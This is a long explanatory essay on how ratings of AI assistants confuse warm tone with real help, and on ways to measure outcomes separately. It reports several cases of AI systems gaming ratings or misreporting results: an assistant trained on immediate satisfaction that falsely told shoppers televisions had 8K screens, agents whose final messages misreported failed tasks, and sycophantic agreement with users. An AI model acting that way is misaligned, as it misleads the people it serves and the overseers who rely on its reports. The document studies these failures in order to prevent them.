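The experiments overlap less than the papers' titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold-training check only on their larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones. Both teams used the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the only model that lost general knowledge in the first experiment. Small models may simply forget more during retraining, particularly on ten times as many conversations.

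The tests also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for answers in the model's own words, while Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for misconceptions and medical questions. A warm model may still pick the right answer from a list but soften it or leave it out when writing to a sad person. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also couldn't show much further decline, because the original models already agreed with the user more than 93 percent of the time.

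In one of Shi and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score fell from 73 to 62 percent when they instructed it to be warm in every reply. Training data is hard to blame for the drop, because they hadn't retrained the model. Chatty phrasing may explain some of it, since the test looks for an exact answer. The model scored best on that test when told to be warm about feelings but direct about facts.

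Shi and colleagues have shown that a drop in accuracy after warm training doesn't prove that warmth caused it, but they haven't explained why cold training left the larger models unharmed. To settle this, researchers could train the same large and small models on original, warm, cold and neutrally reworded replies, then ask them all the same open questions. For now, the loss looks like an avoidable risk of applying warmth everywhere. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also concludes that developers can make empathetic training safer by changing only the training examples.

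### The same kind opening, two conclusions

Developers who want models to be kind without being sycophantic need a test that distinguishes kindness from sycophancy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale for sycophancy and another for whether a reply responds accurately to the user's feelings and respects her choices.

To check the scales, the researchers took 50 requests for advice or support, many of them about quarrels, and had a model write two replies to each. The two replies were similar in length and had the same warm opening sentence and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the facts supported, while the other sided with the user regardless. A test that responded only to the warm opening would therefore give both the same result.

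An older test called ELEPHANT has a "validation" score that counts acknowledging a user's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. It flagged all 50 of the sound replies and 48 of the others. The FIGS judge, which is a language model, flagged none of the sound replies and 48 of the others. ELEPHANT's separate score for accepting the user's view did better than its validation score, flagging 10 percent of the sound replies and 88 percent of the others. But when the researchers varied the style of the replies more widely, that score also flagged most of the sound ones.

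The pairs don't isolate agreement perfectly. In a shortened example, a parent won't let grandparents without flu shots hold a newborn, but gives priority to relatives who tried to get vaccinated. The sound reply supports the health rule and suggests applying it equally to everyone. The other reply calls the parent incredible and the grandparents selfish. Its ending adds both lavish praise and agreement, so the judge may have reacted to either. Still, the sound replies show that a judge can accept a warm opening without treating it as sycophancy.

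Pulipaka and colleagues also tested what happens if a developer removes warmth to get a good score. They had a model write 200 cold replies full of commands. The older validation score flagged only 2.5 percent of them. The FIGS judge found sycophancy in 6.5 percent, but failed 56.5 percent for how they responded to the user's feelings. One user wrote that his fiancée's father had died suddenly and that he had stumbled on affectionate emails suggesting an affair. The reply ordered him to stop reading private correspondence, which was defensible advice but a poor answer to someone in shock, and it didn't mention the death.

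Instructions to put accuracy first had a similar effect on current models. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, while its failures to respond properly to feelings rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. With instructions that also asked for proportionate warmth, sycophancy failures were 24.9 percent and failures to respond properly to feelings were 0.9 percent. The researchers had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so other tests may show a smaller improvement. They didn't measure whether the kinder replies left anyone better off.

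### A working rule

Tone is part of the help if changing the tone alone would change something the user needs from the exchange, other than her opinion of it. If only her opinion would change, the tone is presentation. This depends more on what the user needs than on the industry. A shopper may enjoy a friendly chat, while a passenger about to miss a flight mainly needs another seat.

Suppose a woman who has just learned that she has incurable cancer asks a chatbot about her treatment options. If a kind explanation leaves her less frightened, or better able to name the options the next day, the kindness is part of the help and her rating should reflect it. But kindness can't make up for a missing or wrong option.

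For the customer with the double charge, a warm apology is only presentation, not part of the help. Her refund depends on whether the agent cancels the charge, and a warmer apology doesn't make that more likely.

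## Can a rating be cleaned of tone by better questions or by statistics?

The simplest proposal is to ask two questions instead of one: "Was your problem solved?" and "How was the agent's manner?" A customer who liked the agent can then say so without giving the refund a better score. The company would read the first answer as a measure of help and the second as a measure of tone.

A rater answers both questions from the same memory of the conversation, so the halo effect can affect both answers, as it did when Nisbett and Wilson's students rated a warm teacher's looks. The customer with the double charge would have given good marks on both questions, but only the mark for manner would have been accurate.

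### Do two questions measure two things?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a test for this problem. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria for reading the table. They come down to two requirements:

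- **Convergent validity:** different methods of measuring the same trait should agree.
- **Discriminant validity:** that agreement should be stronger than the correlation between different traits, even when the same method measures both.

In customer support, the two traits are outcome and manner, and the survey is one method. For the other, one employee could look up each refund in the billing system while another reads the conversation and rates the agent's manner without knowing the outcome. Suppose they get these invented correlations:

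| | Survey: solved | Survey: manner | Billing check: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: manner | 0.60 | | |
| Billing check: solved | 0.35 | 0.15 | |
| Independent reader: manner | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The survey has some convergent validity, since customers' answers correlate with the billing check at 0.35 and with the independent reader's ratings at 0.45. It lacks discriminant validity, because the two survey answers correlate more strongly with each other (0.60) than either does with the independent measure of the same trait.

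Kind agents solve hardly any more problems than other agents (0.10), but a company with only the survey would see the 0.60 and could reasonably think otherwise. Customers are also more likely to report a solved problem when a stranger finds the agent kind (0.30), and allowing for the real outcome lowers that correlation only to about 0.28. Something about the kind conversations therefore affects the answers about outcome, probably the tone, though kind agents may also explain things more clearly.

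The same approach could work for AI. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes such a matrix for language models, in which the methods are direct, paraphrased and translated versions of a question.

Asking about each trait separately seems to reduce halo, the tendency for an impression of one trait to affect the scores for others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 2,377 student essays and measured halo as the correlation that remained between scores after accounting for each essay's quality. Scoring each trait in a separate request halved the halo. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its AI judges consider one criterion at a time in its main tests, to limit halo. It is less clear whether AI judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison with trained human graders suggested that the AI judges showed at least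 as much, but a check that used the same scoring scheme for both found no credible excess.

A company can't clear a customer's memory between questions, as it can with a language model by sending each question in a separate request. It could ask each customer only one of the two questions, or ask about manner on the day and about the refund a month later. A customer who gets only one question has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. But she still remembers the apology, so tone will still have some effect on her answer about the refund.

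### What the form says

Small changes in wording may affect what people think they are rating. Frik and colleagues, who studied feedback forms with eBay, advise against labelling thumbs "Helpful" and "Not helpful", because the labels could make users think about their own benefit and overlook problems such as offensive content. That is a reasonable concern for a general feedback button, but a company that wants to know about outcomes needs a narrower label than "Helpful", such as "This fixed my problem".

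More points on the scale won't necessarily help. The eBay users mostly preferred thumbs to five stars, which one user said had "too many shades of gray". They liked choosing from a short list of reasons after the click and found eight options manageable, but most didn't realise they could choose more than one. A form that makes people choose between "solved my problem" and "liked the tone" will hide the cases where both are true.

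The forms that companies use now are better at detecting a bad tone than a good one. In the products the team inspected, the lists of reasons always covered output quality, including accuracy and tone. But companies nearly always asked for negative feedback and asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. A company can therefore learn that users disliked a curt reply, but it may not learn why they liked a charming one. About half of the 13 users thought that reasons would be useful for positive feedback too, and their suggestions included "liked the tone" and "accurate and relevant text". Adding both to the form would be a simple way to start separating tone from help.

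Frik and colleagues recommend offering six to eight reasons for each kind of feedback, all optional, because people who feel obliged to explain may leave without voting. That creates another selection problem, since the people who give reasons may differ from those who don't. The study used imagined problems to test whether people could use the form. It did not test whether their reasons were true. All the participants were eBay customers, and eBay funded the work and employed two of the four researchers.

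### Five scores and none for tone

AI developers have tried a longer version of the two-question survey. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia worried that models trained on overall preferences would learn to write long answers regardless of quality. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore had about 200 annotators score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected scores for 21,362 answers from stronger models, with at least three annotators for each. The other four scores had these correlations with helpfulness:

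| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

The last row is encouraging because annotators who scored length separately didn't rate longer answers as much more helpful, unlike annotators in many other datasets.

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness scores is harder to interpret. It is higher than the agreement between two annotators scoring the same answer's correctness, which was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, with each annotator treated as a method, helpfulness and correctness are barely separate traits. The comparison is rough, because the two figures are different statistics and averaging several annotators' scores would raise the correlation. The overlap may also be legitimate, since the guidelines define helpfulness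 as overall quality and a wrong answer is seldom much use.

None of the five scores measures tone. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected preferences on more than 40,000 pairs of answers, does not measure it either. Its guidelines come closest with a box to tick if an answer changes style partway through. An annotator who enjoys a friendly answer can record that only in a score meant for something else, most likely helpfulness.

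The annotators also had to explain each choice in a sentence or two. About half of the explanations contained words related to correctness, about half words related to coherence, and 31 percent mentioned length or detail. The researchers' word lists had no terms for friendliness, so the analysis can't show how often it mattered. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had a language model classify similar explanations, but again only by the original five attributes.

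People's explanations for their choices are also prone to a halo effect. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) asked people how well a chatbot had done on qualities such as fluency and creativity, and how much each quality had influenced their choice of that chatbot. The two sets of answers were highly correlated. People may choose chatbots for the things they do well, or they may just give their favourite high scores on both questions.

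Adding a score for tone would at least let developers decide how much tone counts. The HelpSteer2 reward model predicts all five scores, and the team combined them into one reward using weights that worked well on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Verbosity got a negative weight, −0.33 in the larger model, so if two answers scored equally on everything else, the shorter one got a higher reward. A developer could similarly give warmth a weight of zero, or a positive weight for conversations about grief.

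### Ranking chatbots with tone held equal

A company that already has millions of votes may prefer to correct them afterwards. Chatbot Arena does this in its rankings. The basic method gives each chatbot a strength, s, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how often one beats another. The adjusted method adds the features of the two answers:

d = (s of A − s of B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in tone) + …

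A regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. The new strengths predict how often each chatbot would win if both answers had the same length and tone. A chatbot that won because its answers were long and cheerful will therefore fall in the ranking.

The first version, called style control, adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, reported that with these adjustments Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts with a version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. By October 2026, style control was the leaderboard's default view, according to LLM Reference's *chatbot arena* page.

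In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone. A Gemini model labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost slightly even to very negative answers, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

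After the adjustment for style and sentiment, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick fell in the overall ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena describes the changes as notable but doesn't state in the text how many places each model moved. Maverick's fall is the most interesting because this version had been far more enthusiastic than Meta's public release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The adjustment seems to have removed some of the ranking advantage that Maverick gained from this customisation.

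Tone explained much less than length did. The weights were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. When the team left length and formatting out of the analysis, the weight for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so part of the apparent preference for cheerful answers was a preference for longer or better laid-out ones.

The tone labels also pick up content. One of LMArena's examples of a "very negative" tone is a reply to someone who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot answers that this never happened and calls the question nonsense. The reply is blunt and corrects a false belief, and voters could have disliked it for either reason. Holding this label equal between two chatbots therefore also partly holds equal how much they disagree with users.

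### Removing too much

LMArena's example of a merely "negative" tone has a different problem, because the reply is also wrong. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot remarks that the user needn't have mentioned that Sally is a girl, then answers seven, when the right answer is one. If voters reject replies like this because the arithmetic is wrong, the regression will attribute some of the loss to their tone.

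The same thing can happen with good answers. Suppose a friendly tone really adds 0.1 to d, each point of help adds 0.5, and a chatbot's friendly answers are on average 0.4 points more helpful than its plain ones. A regression that can't see help will give friendliness a weight of roughly

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3

A chatbot that is always friendly then loses 0.3 compared with a plain one, though its tone had added only 0.1. If the friendly answers were 0.4 points less helpful, the estimated weight would be −0.1, and the adjustment would reward friendliness. The chatbot strengths in the model account for differences in average quality between chatbots, but not for differences between one chatbot's good and bad answers.

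In its account of style control, Arena acknowledges this risk for length, since working through a hard question step by step can make an answer both longer and better. It proposes randomised trials as a solution. But neither trials nor regressions can show when warmth is part of the help and should count.

Correcting for a feature can reverse the bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined RewardBench, whose designers had tried to keep length from revealing the right answer by ensuring that the better answer was no longer than the worse one. Always choosing the shorter answer was then correct for 59.7 percent of pairs. The HelpSteer2 team tuned its negative weight for verbosity on RewardBench, so some of that weight may reflect the benchmark's bias toward short answers rather than what makes an answer good.

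The same paper suggests how to check a corrected score. A good judge should change its verdict when an edit affects quality, and only then. The researchers tested seven AI judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. When set to comparable levels of stability, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that should have mattered.

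A developer who has removed the influence of tone from a reward model also needs to test whether it still scores wrong answers lower than right ones, because a model that gave every answer the same score would also be unaffected by tone. Paired replies like those in FIGS, with the same warm opening and different conclusions, suit this test.

### Reward models and style

Developers can try to remove the influence of tone from the reward model itself, so that it doesn't pass a bias on to the chatbot. One approach, used in HelpSteer2, is to have the model learn separate scores and let developers choose the weights. Another would be to train it to give equal scores to pairs of replies with the same content in different tones. Ordinary preference data lack the tone scores needed for the first approach and the carefully matched rewrites needed for the second. Both could also overcorrect, for the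 reasons above.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, have a more modest aim. When developers train a model in rounds, with each round based on judgments of the model's latest answers, a slight preference for some feature can grow from one round to the next. Their method tries to keep it at its original size:

1. GPT-4o guesses which features explain each human choice in the original data. It picks one option in each of five groups, one of which is tone.
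2. A smaller model learns to predict which features people would want for a new prompt.
3. The researchers adjust those predictions so that the overall mix of features matches the original data.
4. They turn the chosen features into written instructions, and the chatbot answers the prompt under those instructions.
5. The training method picks the better of two such answers, and the chatbot learns from the choice.

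A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on a standard test of answer quality than models trained in rounds without it. Its answers also grew less in length, which the researchers hadn't specifically aimed for. The method might have limited the growth of cheerfulness in Meta's characters, but it doesn't remove the influence of tone on training. If the original annotators gave friendly answers too much credit, it preserves that preference at its original strength.

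### Measuring the leak

A company can avoid much of this guesswork with an experiment on its own customers. Suppose a support system writes its replies as usual, and a second program rewrites a randomly chosen half of them in a warmer tone without changing the facts. Later the company asks everyone whether their problem was solved. The numbers here are invented:

| | Customers who say "solved" |
|---|---|
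| Plain replies | 70% |
| The same content, rewritten warmly | 78% |

The two groups got the same help, so the 8-point difference in their ratings comes from tone. The company now compares two other systems, a warm one that scores 76 percent and a plain one that scores 72 percent. Subtracting the 8 points for tone gives the warm system 76 − 8 = 68 percent, so it goes from 4 points above the plain one to 4 points below.

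This calculation assumes that the leak is additive, meaning that warmth adds the same 8 points to every system's score, however good its help. That can't be exactly right, because it would lower a warm system's score from 97 percent to 89 percent, and warmth has little room to raise a score that high. The company could instead assume that warmth multiplies the odds of a "yes" by a fixed amount. In the experiment the odds rose from 70:30 to 78:22, a factor of about 1.52. Dividing by that factor lowers the 97 percent only to 95.5 percent. It lowers the 76 percent system to 67.6 percent, so the choice of assumption hardly matters there.

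A bigger worry is that warmth may raise ratings by different amounts in solved and unsolved cases. Suppose it adds 4 points when the problem is solved and 16 when it isn't. If two-thirds of the cases in the experiment were solved, the average is still 8. But a warm system that solves only half its cases would get 10 extra points, so the standard correction would leave its rating 2 points too high. The fewer cases a warm system solves, the larger this error becomes. To fix it, the company would have to know which cases were solved.

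The experiment also needs a lot of customers. With 1,000 answers in each of the four groups (two in the experiment and one for each system being compared), the final 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 5.4 points, so the company couldn't be confident that the plain system was better. With 4,000 answers in each group, the margin falls to about 2.7 points, and the company could be confident.

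Other readers should check that the rewritten replies are about as warm as the warm system's, since a gushing rewrite might affect ratings more than a polite one. The method works best for exchanges with a single reply, because a customer who gets a warmer first reply may ask different questions afterwards. The company needs to repeat the experiment when its customers or products change, or when it updates a language model that supplies the ratings. Sunkavalli found that new versions of AI judges shifted essay scores by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

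Even a perfect correction wouldn't give the company its solution rate. The 68 percent is an estimate of the share of customers who would have said "solved" if the warm system had written plainly. Some of those customers, like the one with the double charge, would still have been mistaken.

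## How can outcomes be measured and combined with ratings of tone?

To learn whether the customer with the double charge got her refund, a company has to check her account, either automatically or through an expert audit. It can also look for indirect evidence in repeat contacts, or ask customers for a rating once they know the result. All of these measures miss some failures, and a system can score well on any of them without helping the customer.

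### Checking the final state

After a conversation, an automatic check compares the company's records with what they should contain. For the double charge, it would look for a refund of the second payment. The check costs almost nothing to run, but someone must first define the right result for each kind of request. Testing a system before release also requires a simulated company for the system to act on.

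In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) used checks of this kind to test satisfaction ratings. Simulated customers brought retail and airline problems to AI agents, and three people then rated 150 of the conversations on seven-point scales without knowing the results. The agent had failed the task in 23 of the 40 conversations rated 5 or more for satisfaction (57.5 percent), about the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 percent). Among conversations with high ratings for respect and tone, the agent had failed in 64 percent.

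The researchers go too far in concluding that satisfaction carries essentially no information about success. They had only 40 conversations, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 42 to 73 percent, and the raters were judging other people's invented problems. Average ratings were also more useful than single ones, as they were for the airline's call-centre agents. A language model that rated satisfaction from the conversation alone scored the worse of two AI agents higher in at most about 10 percent of pairs when their success rates clearly differed, but in 30 percent when the rates were less than 10 percentage points apart. Developers choosing between two late versions of one product are usually comparing success rates that close.

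A language model that was also given the agent's actions and the customer's goal was more accurate on single conversations. Of the conversations it approved, 20 percent had failed, compared with 40 percent of all conversations. But it misjudged 31 percent of the close pairs.

The easiest check is whether a conversation ended normally. It identified the agents that the researchers had deliberately cut short, but it missed 96.5 percent of failures in the main test because those conversations ended normally. People gave an average satisfaction rating of 4.64 out of 7 to one agent that had to stop after a few steps and solved nothing.

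An agent can reach the correct final state but make a payment before the user has agreed to it. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) therefore also check the agent's actions in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo, which makes an assistant called Fo, and they tested Fo in a simulated world of businesses and mailboxes. Some tasks are traps, designed to lead the assistant into doing something the user hasn't approved, such as sending a draft. Each trap has a matching task in which the user does approve, so an assistant can't get a good score by refusing everything. Fo completed 71 percent of its errands and avoided violations in 94 percent of the traps. Three ordinary models with basic instructions completed 50 to 64 percent and avoided violations in 59 to 75 percent. Because Wajo designed both the product and the test, the study is more useful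 as an example of how to build such a test than as evidence of how good Fo is.

### Counting repeat contacts and hand-offs

Repeat contact is easy to measure because companies already log it, but the rate can be low because customers gave up. Suppose system A solves 80 of 100 cases, and 16 of the 20 customers with unsolved problems come back. System B solves 70 of 100, but only 15 of the other 30 customers come back, because B has reassured the rest or worn them out. B has the lower repeat-contact rate, 15 percent to A's 16. A company could also lower the rate by hiding its phone number or telling people to wait until the counting period is over. To find the unsolved problems that the rate misses, it would have to check the accounts of some customers who didn't come back.

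Hand-offs to human staff create a similar problem. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents that the bank Nubank has deployed. The bank calculates a Net Promoter Score from ratings given right after a conversation. It also tracks the self-service rate, the share of requests resolved without a human agent. In A/B tests against earlier versions, the agent that handles missing bank cards raised the Net Promoter Score by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29.

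Satisfaction and the self-service rate are more convincing together, because a company can raise either one without improving its AI. Say an AI agent satisfies 80 percent of customers in 60 easy cases and 30 percent in 40 hard ones, for an average of 60 percent. If it hands 30 of the hard cases to people, its average rises to 73 percent even though its work is no better. The self-service rate would fall, which would make the change visible. A company could also raise the self-service rate by making human staff hard to reach, but satisfaction would then probably fall.

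A charming agent that persuades people to stop asking could still do well on both. Nubank also tracks how many customers return, but the paper gives no figures for this, so its results don't show how many people received their cards.

### Auditing a random sample

An expert who opens the customer's account can notice failures that no existing check covers. This is slow and expensive, so companies audit samples. If a system solves 80 percent of its cases, an audit of 400 cases has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish it from a system that solves 70 percent, but not from one that solves 78 percent.

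The sample must be random, because customers who leave ratings aren't typical. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods company, only 6 percent of which had a rating. When a language model scored every transcript, average satisfaction was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the rated sessions. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis. Their own results show its main weakness, which is that the model's separate scores for the agent, the outcome and other aspects were almost interchangeable, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. Scoring every transcript deals with the problem of who answers surveys, but not the halo effect.

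Companies can also use experts to improve AI judges. At Nubank, three analysts labelled conversations on questions such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. Software then rewrote the judges' instructions to match the analysts' majority verdicts. On new cases, the judges matched the majority verdict 73 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the question. Versions of the agent with fewer faults by these measures also got better satisfaction ratings, which Gupta and colleagues take as validation. But that comparison doesn't test whether the judges predict outcomes.

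Random audits are fairly hard to game if auditors don't rely on the transcript. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did tasks on copies of real websites for simulated users. Among the runs in which agents lost points on tasks such as sending an email, 26 percent ended with a message that misreported what had happened. An auditor who read only that message might have passed the run.

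### Rating after the result is known

A customer who rates an agent on the day they talk has to predict the outcome, and the agent can influence her prediction. Suppose a refund is worth +1 to her and no refund −1, and the real chance of a refund is 60 percent. The exchange is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If a warm assurance makes her 90 percent confident of a refund, she will value the exchange at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Once customers know their results, the average value they give goes back to 0.2.

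*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A language model simulates the results, because waiting for real ones would be slow and letting bad ones happen could harm people. The simulations may be wrong, but the model can produce them without seeing what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant can't make the results look better by raising false hopes.

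The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, it worked like this:

1. A small Llama model advised a simulated customer on three products. The assistant could see all their features, but the customer had to ask about them.
2. A larger Llama model played the customer, who had a requirement such as an 8K screen and chose one product or none.
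3. For ordinary training, the larger model compared two such exchanges straight after the decision and picked the better one. For hindsight training, it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The researchers trained one assistant on each kind of comparison, using 10,000 examples.

They also calculated each customer's "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when a suitable television cost $600 scored 0.75. As ordinary training went on, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. With hindsight training, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

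The training used no human ratings, so the researchers then tested two of the trained assistants on 100 people each. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked the assistant questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
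|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer either assistant, but the two assistants differed by more than a point on the second rating.

The experiment was artificial, since participants chose from prepared questions, received prepared answers and spent none of their own money. The assistants also differed in how truthful their claims were, so the results don't show whether hindsight removes the effect of a warm tone. Hindsight probably removes only part of that effect, since a customer who got her refund can still give extra credit for a pleasant chat. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before the second rating, so an assistant could talk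 them out of a suitable product without losing points. Outside a laboratory, a company would also have to wait for results, and many customers might ignore a survey about a month-old conversation.

Li and colleagues found another way late ratings can go wrong. Their simulated users rated each action task when the agent finished and again after seeing what had changed on the website. For failed tasks, average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39, and the share of users who thought the agent had done the job fell from 56 to 27 percent. The second rating distinguished success from failure better. But some users had told the agent to let them review a message before sending it. When the agent obeyed, its rating fell from 3.69 to 1.86, because the simulated user still had the original instruction to send the message. The automatic check made the same mistake. Both methods need to assess the agent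 against what that particular user asked for.

Two other recent methods use what users write next to judge an answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) covers cases such as a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a long answer and complains. The model reassesses its answer in light of the complaint, and training makes the words that now look wrong less likely. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first has a model decide whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and treats thanks for effort, sarcasm and silence as unclear. This is a sensible way to keep politeness out of an outcome measure. But neither method helps with a refund that fails after the conversation ends, because the user doesn't yet know about the problem.

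### Three ways to combine the scores

A company that scores outcome and tone separately has to decide what to do when one system scores higher on outcome and another scores higher on tone. For example, system A might score 0.8 on outcome and 0.3 on tone, while system B scores 0.7 and 0.9.

The most common approach is a weighted sum. If outcome has weight w and tone has weight 1 − w, A wins only if

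0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w)

which simplifies to 0.1w > 0.6(1 − w), or w > 6/7. Outcome therefore needs more than about 86 percent of the weight. A manager who gives it 80 percent may think she has put outcomes first, but she will choose B, by 0.74 to 0.70.

The weights also depend on how the company scores tone. If a new survey compressed the tone scores to 0.45 for A and 0.75 for B, outcomes would need only more than 3/4 of the weight for A to rank first, although neither system had changed. The company's choice is clearer when stated as the amount of tone it would give up for one more solved case in every hundred. With a weight of 6/7 on outcomes, that amount is six points (0.06) on the tone scale.

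A second approach sets a minimum outcome score and considers tone only above it. With a minimum of 0.78, A wins regardless of the tone scores. But small audits make this rule unreliable. If A really solves 80 percent of cases, an audit of 100 cases would put it below the minimum more than a quarter of the time. An audit of 400 would do so about one time in seven, and an audit of 1,600 about one time in fifty.

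A minimum also ignores differences above it. Suppose system C scores 0.95 on outcome and 0.25 on tone. Both A and C pass, and A then wins for its slightly nicer tone, even though it solves 15 fewer cases in every hundred. It would be better to rank systems by outcome and use tone only when their outcomes are too close to separate. Bodhwani and colleagues provide some support for treating close scores as ties. When they let their AI judge decline to rank agents whose scores were within its sampling error, its error rate on the remaining close pairs fell from 31 to 15 percent.

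Similarly, Olieslagers and colleagues report violations separately so that completing more errands can't make up for an unauthorised email.

A minimum can also apply to single replies during training. Han and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for predicted hearts, and it learned to say goodbye too often. They suggest giving that reward only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They had used a separate set of prompts for each reward, so on the prompts used for hearts, a cheerful goodbye apparently didn't have to be helpful to earn a high reward. Under their proposal, a goodbye could still earn a reward at the natural end of a chat, but not when the user was confused. They left this for future work, and it would work less well if the helpfulness score itself favoured warmth. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, call the use of reactions in this kind of training an open research question.

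The third approach uses tone only for monitoring. A wins again because outcome alone decides, and the tone scores go to a dashboard. Because no system is trained on these scores, they remain useful as a warning, much as testers' unease about ChatGPT's tone was a clue to a deeper fault. But the system also gets no reward for being kind, so it may become curt, which matters far more to someone whose father has just died than to someone asking for a refund.

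For requests like refunds, ranking by outcome and breaking ties by tone seems the best of these rules. It gives customers a more pleasant agent without worsening outcomes. A weighted sum makes sense only if the company would accept more unsolved cases in return for a better tone, and has worked out how many.

### From collection to release

Researchers and companies have tried many parts of a process that keeps outcome and tone separate, but they have not tested the whole of it. It could look like this:

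| Step | What the company does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort | Separates requests with a record to check, requests whose result appears later, and the rest | Proposed |
| 2. Collect | Gets outcomes from records, audits and late ratings, and tone scores from readers who don't know the outcome | Late ratings tested in a simulated shop; the combination only proposed |
| 3. Calibrate | Compares AI judges with experts | Tested at a bank |
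| 4. Train | Rewards outcomes, and rewards reactions only when a reply is helpful | Hindsight training tested with simulated customers; the condition on reactions only proposed |
| 5. Test before release | Runs simulated customers and checks both the final state and the agent's actions | Tested in simulation |
| 6. Try on a few customers | Assigns them at random, then audits some cases, including silent customers and hand-offs | Small trials in use at a bank; this kind of audit only proposed |
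| 7. Decide | Waits for results, ranks by outcome, breaks ties by tone and lets experts object | Proposed as a whole; OpenAI has promised to give experts more weight |
| 8. Monitor | Repeats the audit when the model, the judge or the customers change | Proposed |

In step 3, the judge should come from a different developer than the agent. When Bodhwani and colleagues compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge, the Claude judge gave Claude agents an advantage of about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. In step 5, some of the simulated customers should be difficult to deal with. When the researchers replaced their standard customer with a range of personalities, including impatient and distrustful ones, the average success rate in one set of tests fell from 47 to 27 percent.

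Step 7 is probably the hardest for a company to accept. If customers discover failed refunds on their monthly statements, the company has to wait at least a month before deciding, whereas Meta's A/B tests took seven days. The company could release a new version to a small share of customers sooner, but it would have to resist expanding the trial just because the early ratings were good.

### Requests with no checkable outcome

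Outcome measures may not apply to much of what people ask chatbots, because no database contains the right answer to questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend. Suppose a company can check 40 percent of its requests, and its chatbot succeeds in 90 percent of those. If the company knows nothing about the rest, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent. Choosing models based only on the requests it can check could also favour ones that handle refunds well and grief badly.

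This is a good objection to relying only on automatic checks, but a weaker argument for going back to immediate ratings. Bodhwani and colleagues also looked at conversations in which people got help with mathematics, and 12 of the 31 that users had rated 8 or more out of 10 had ended with a wrong answer. In mathematics, somebody can at least discover the mistake. When nobody can check the answer, an immediate rating has the same weaknesses, and the company is less likely to notice them.

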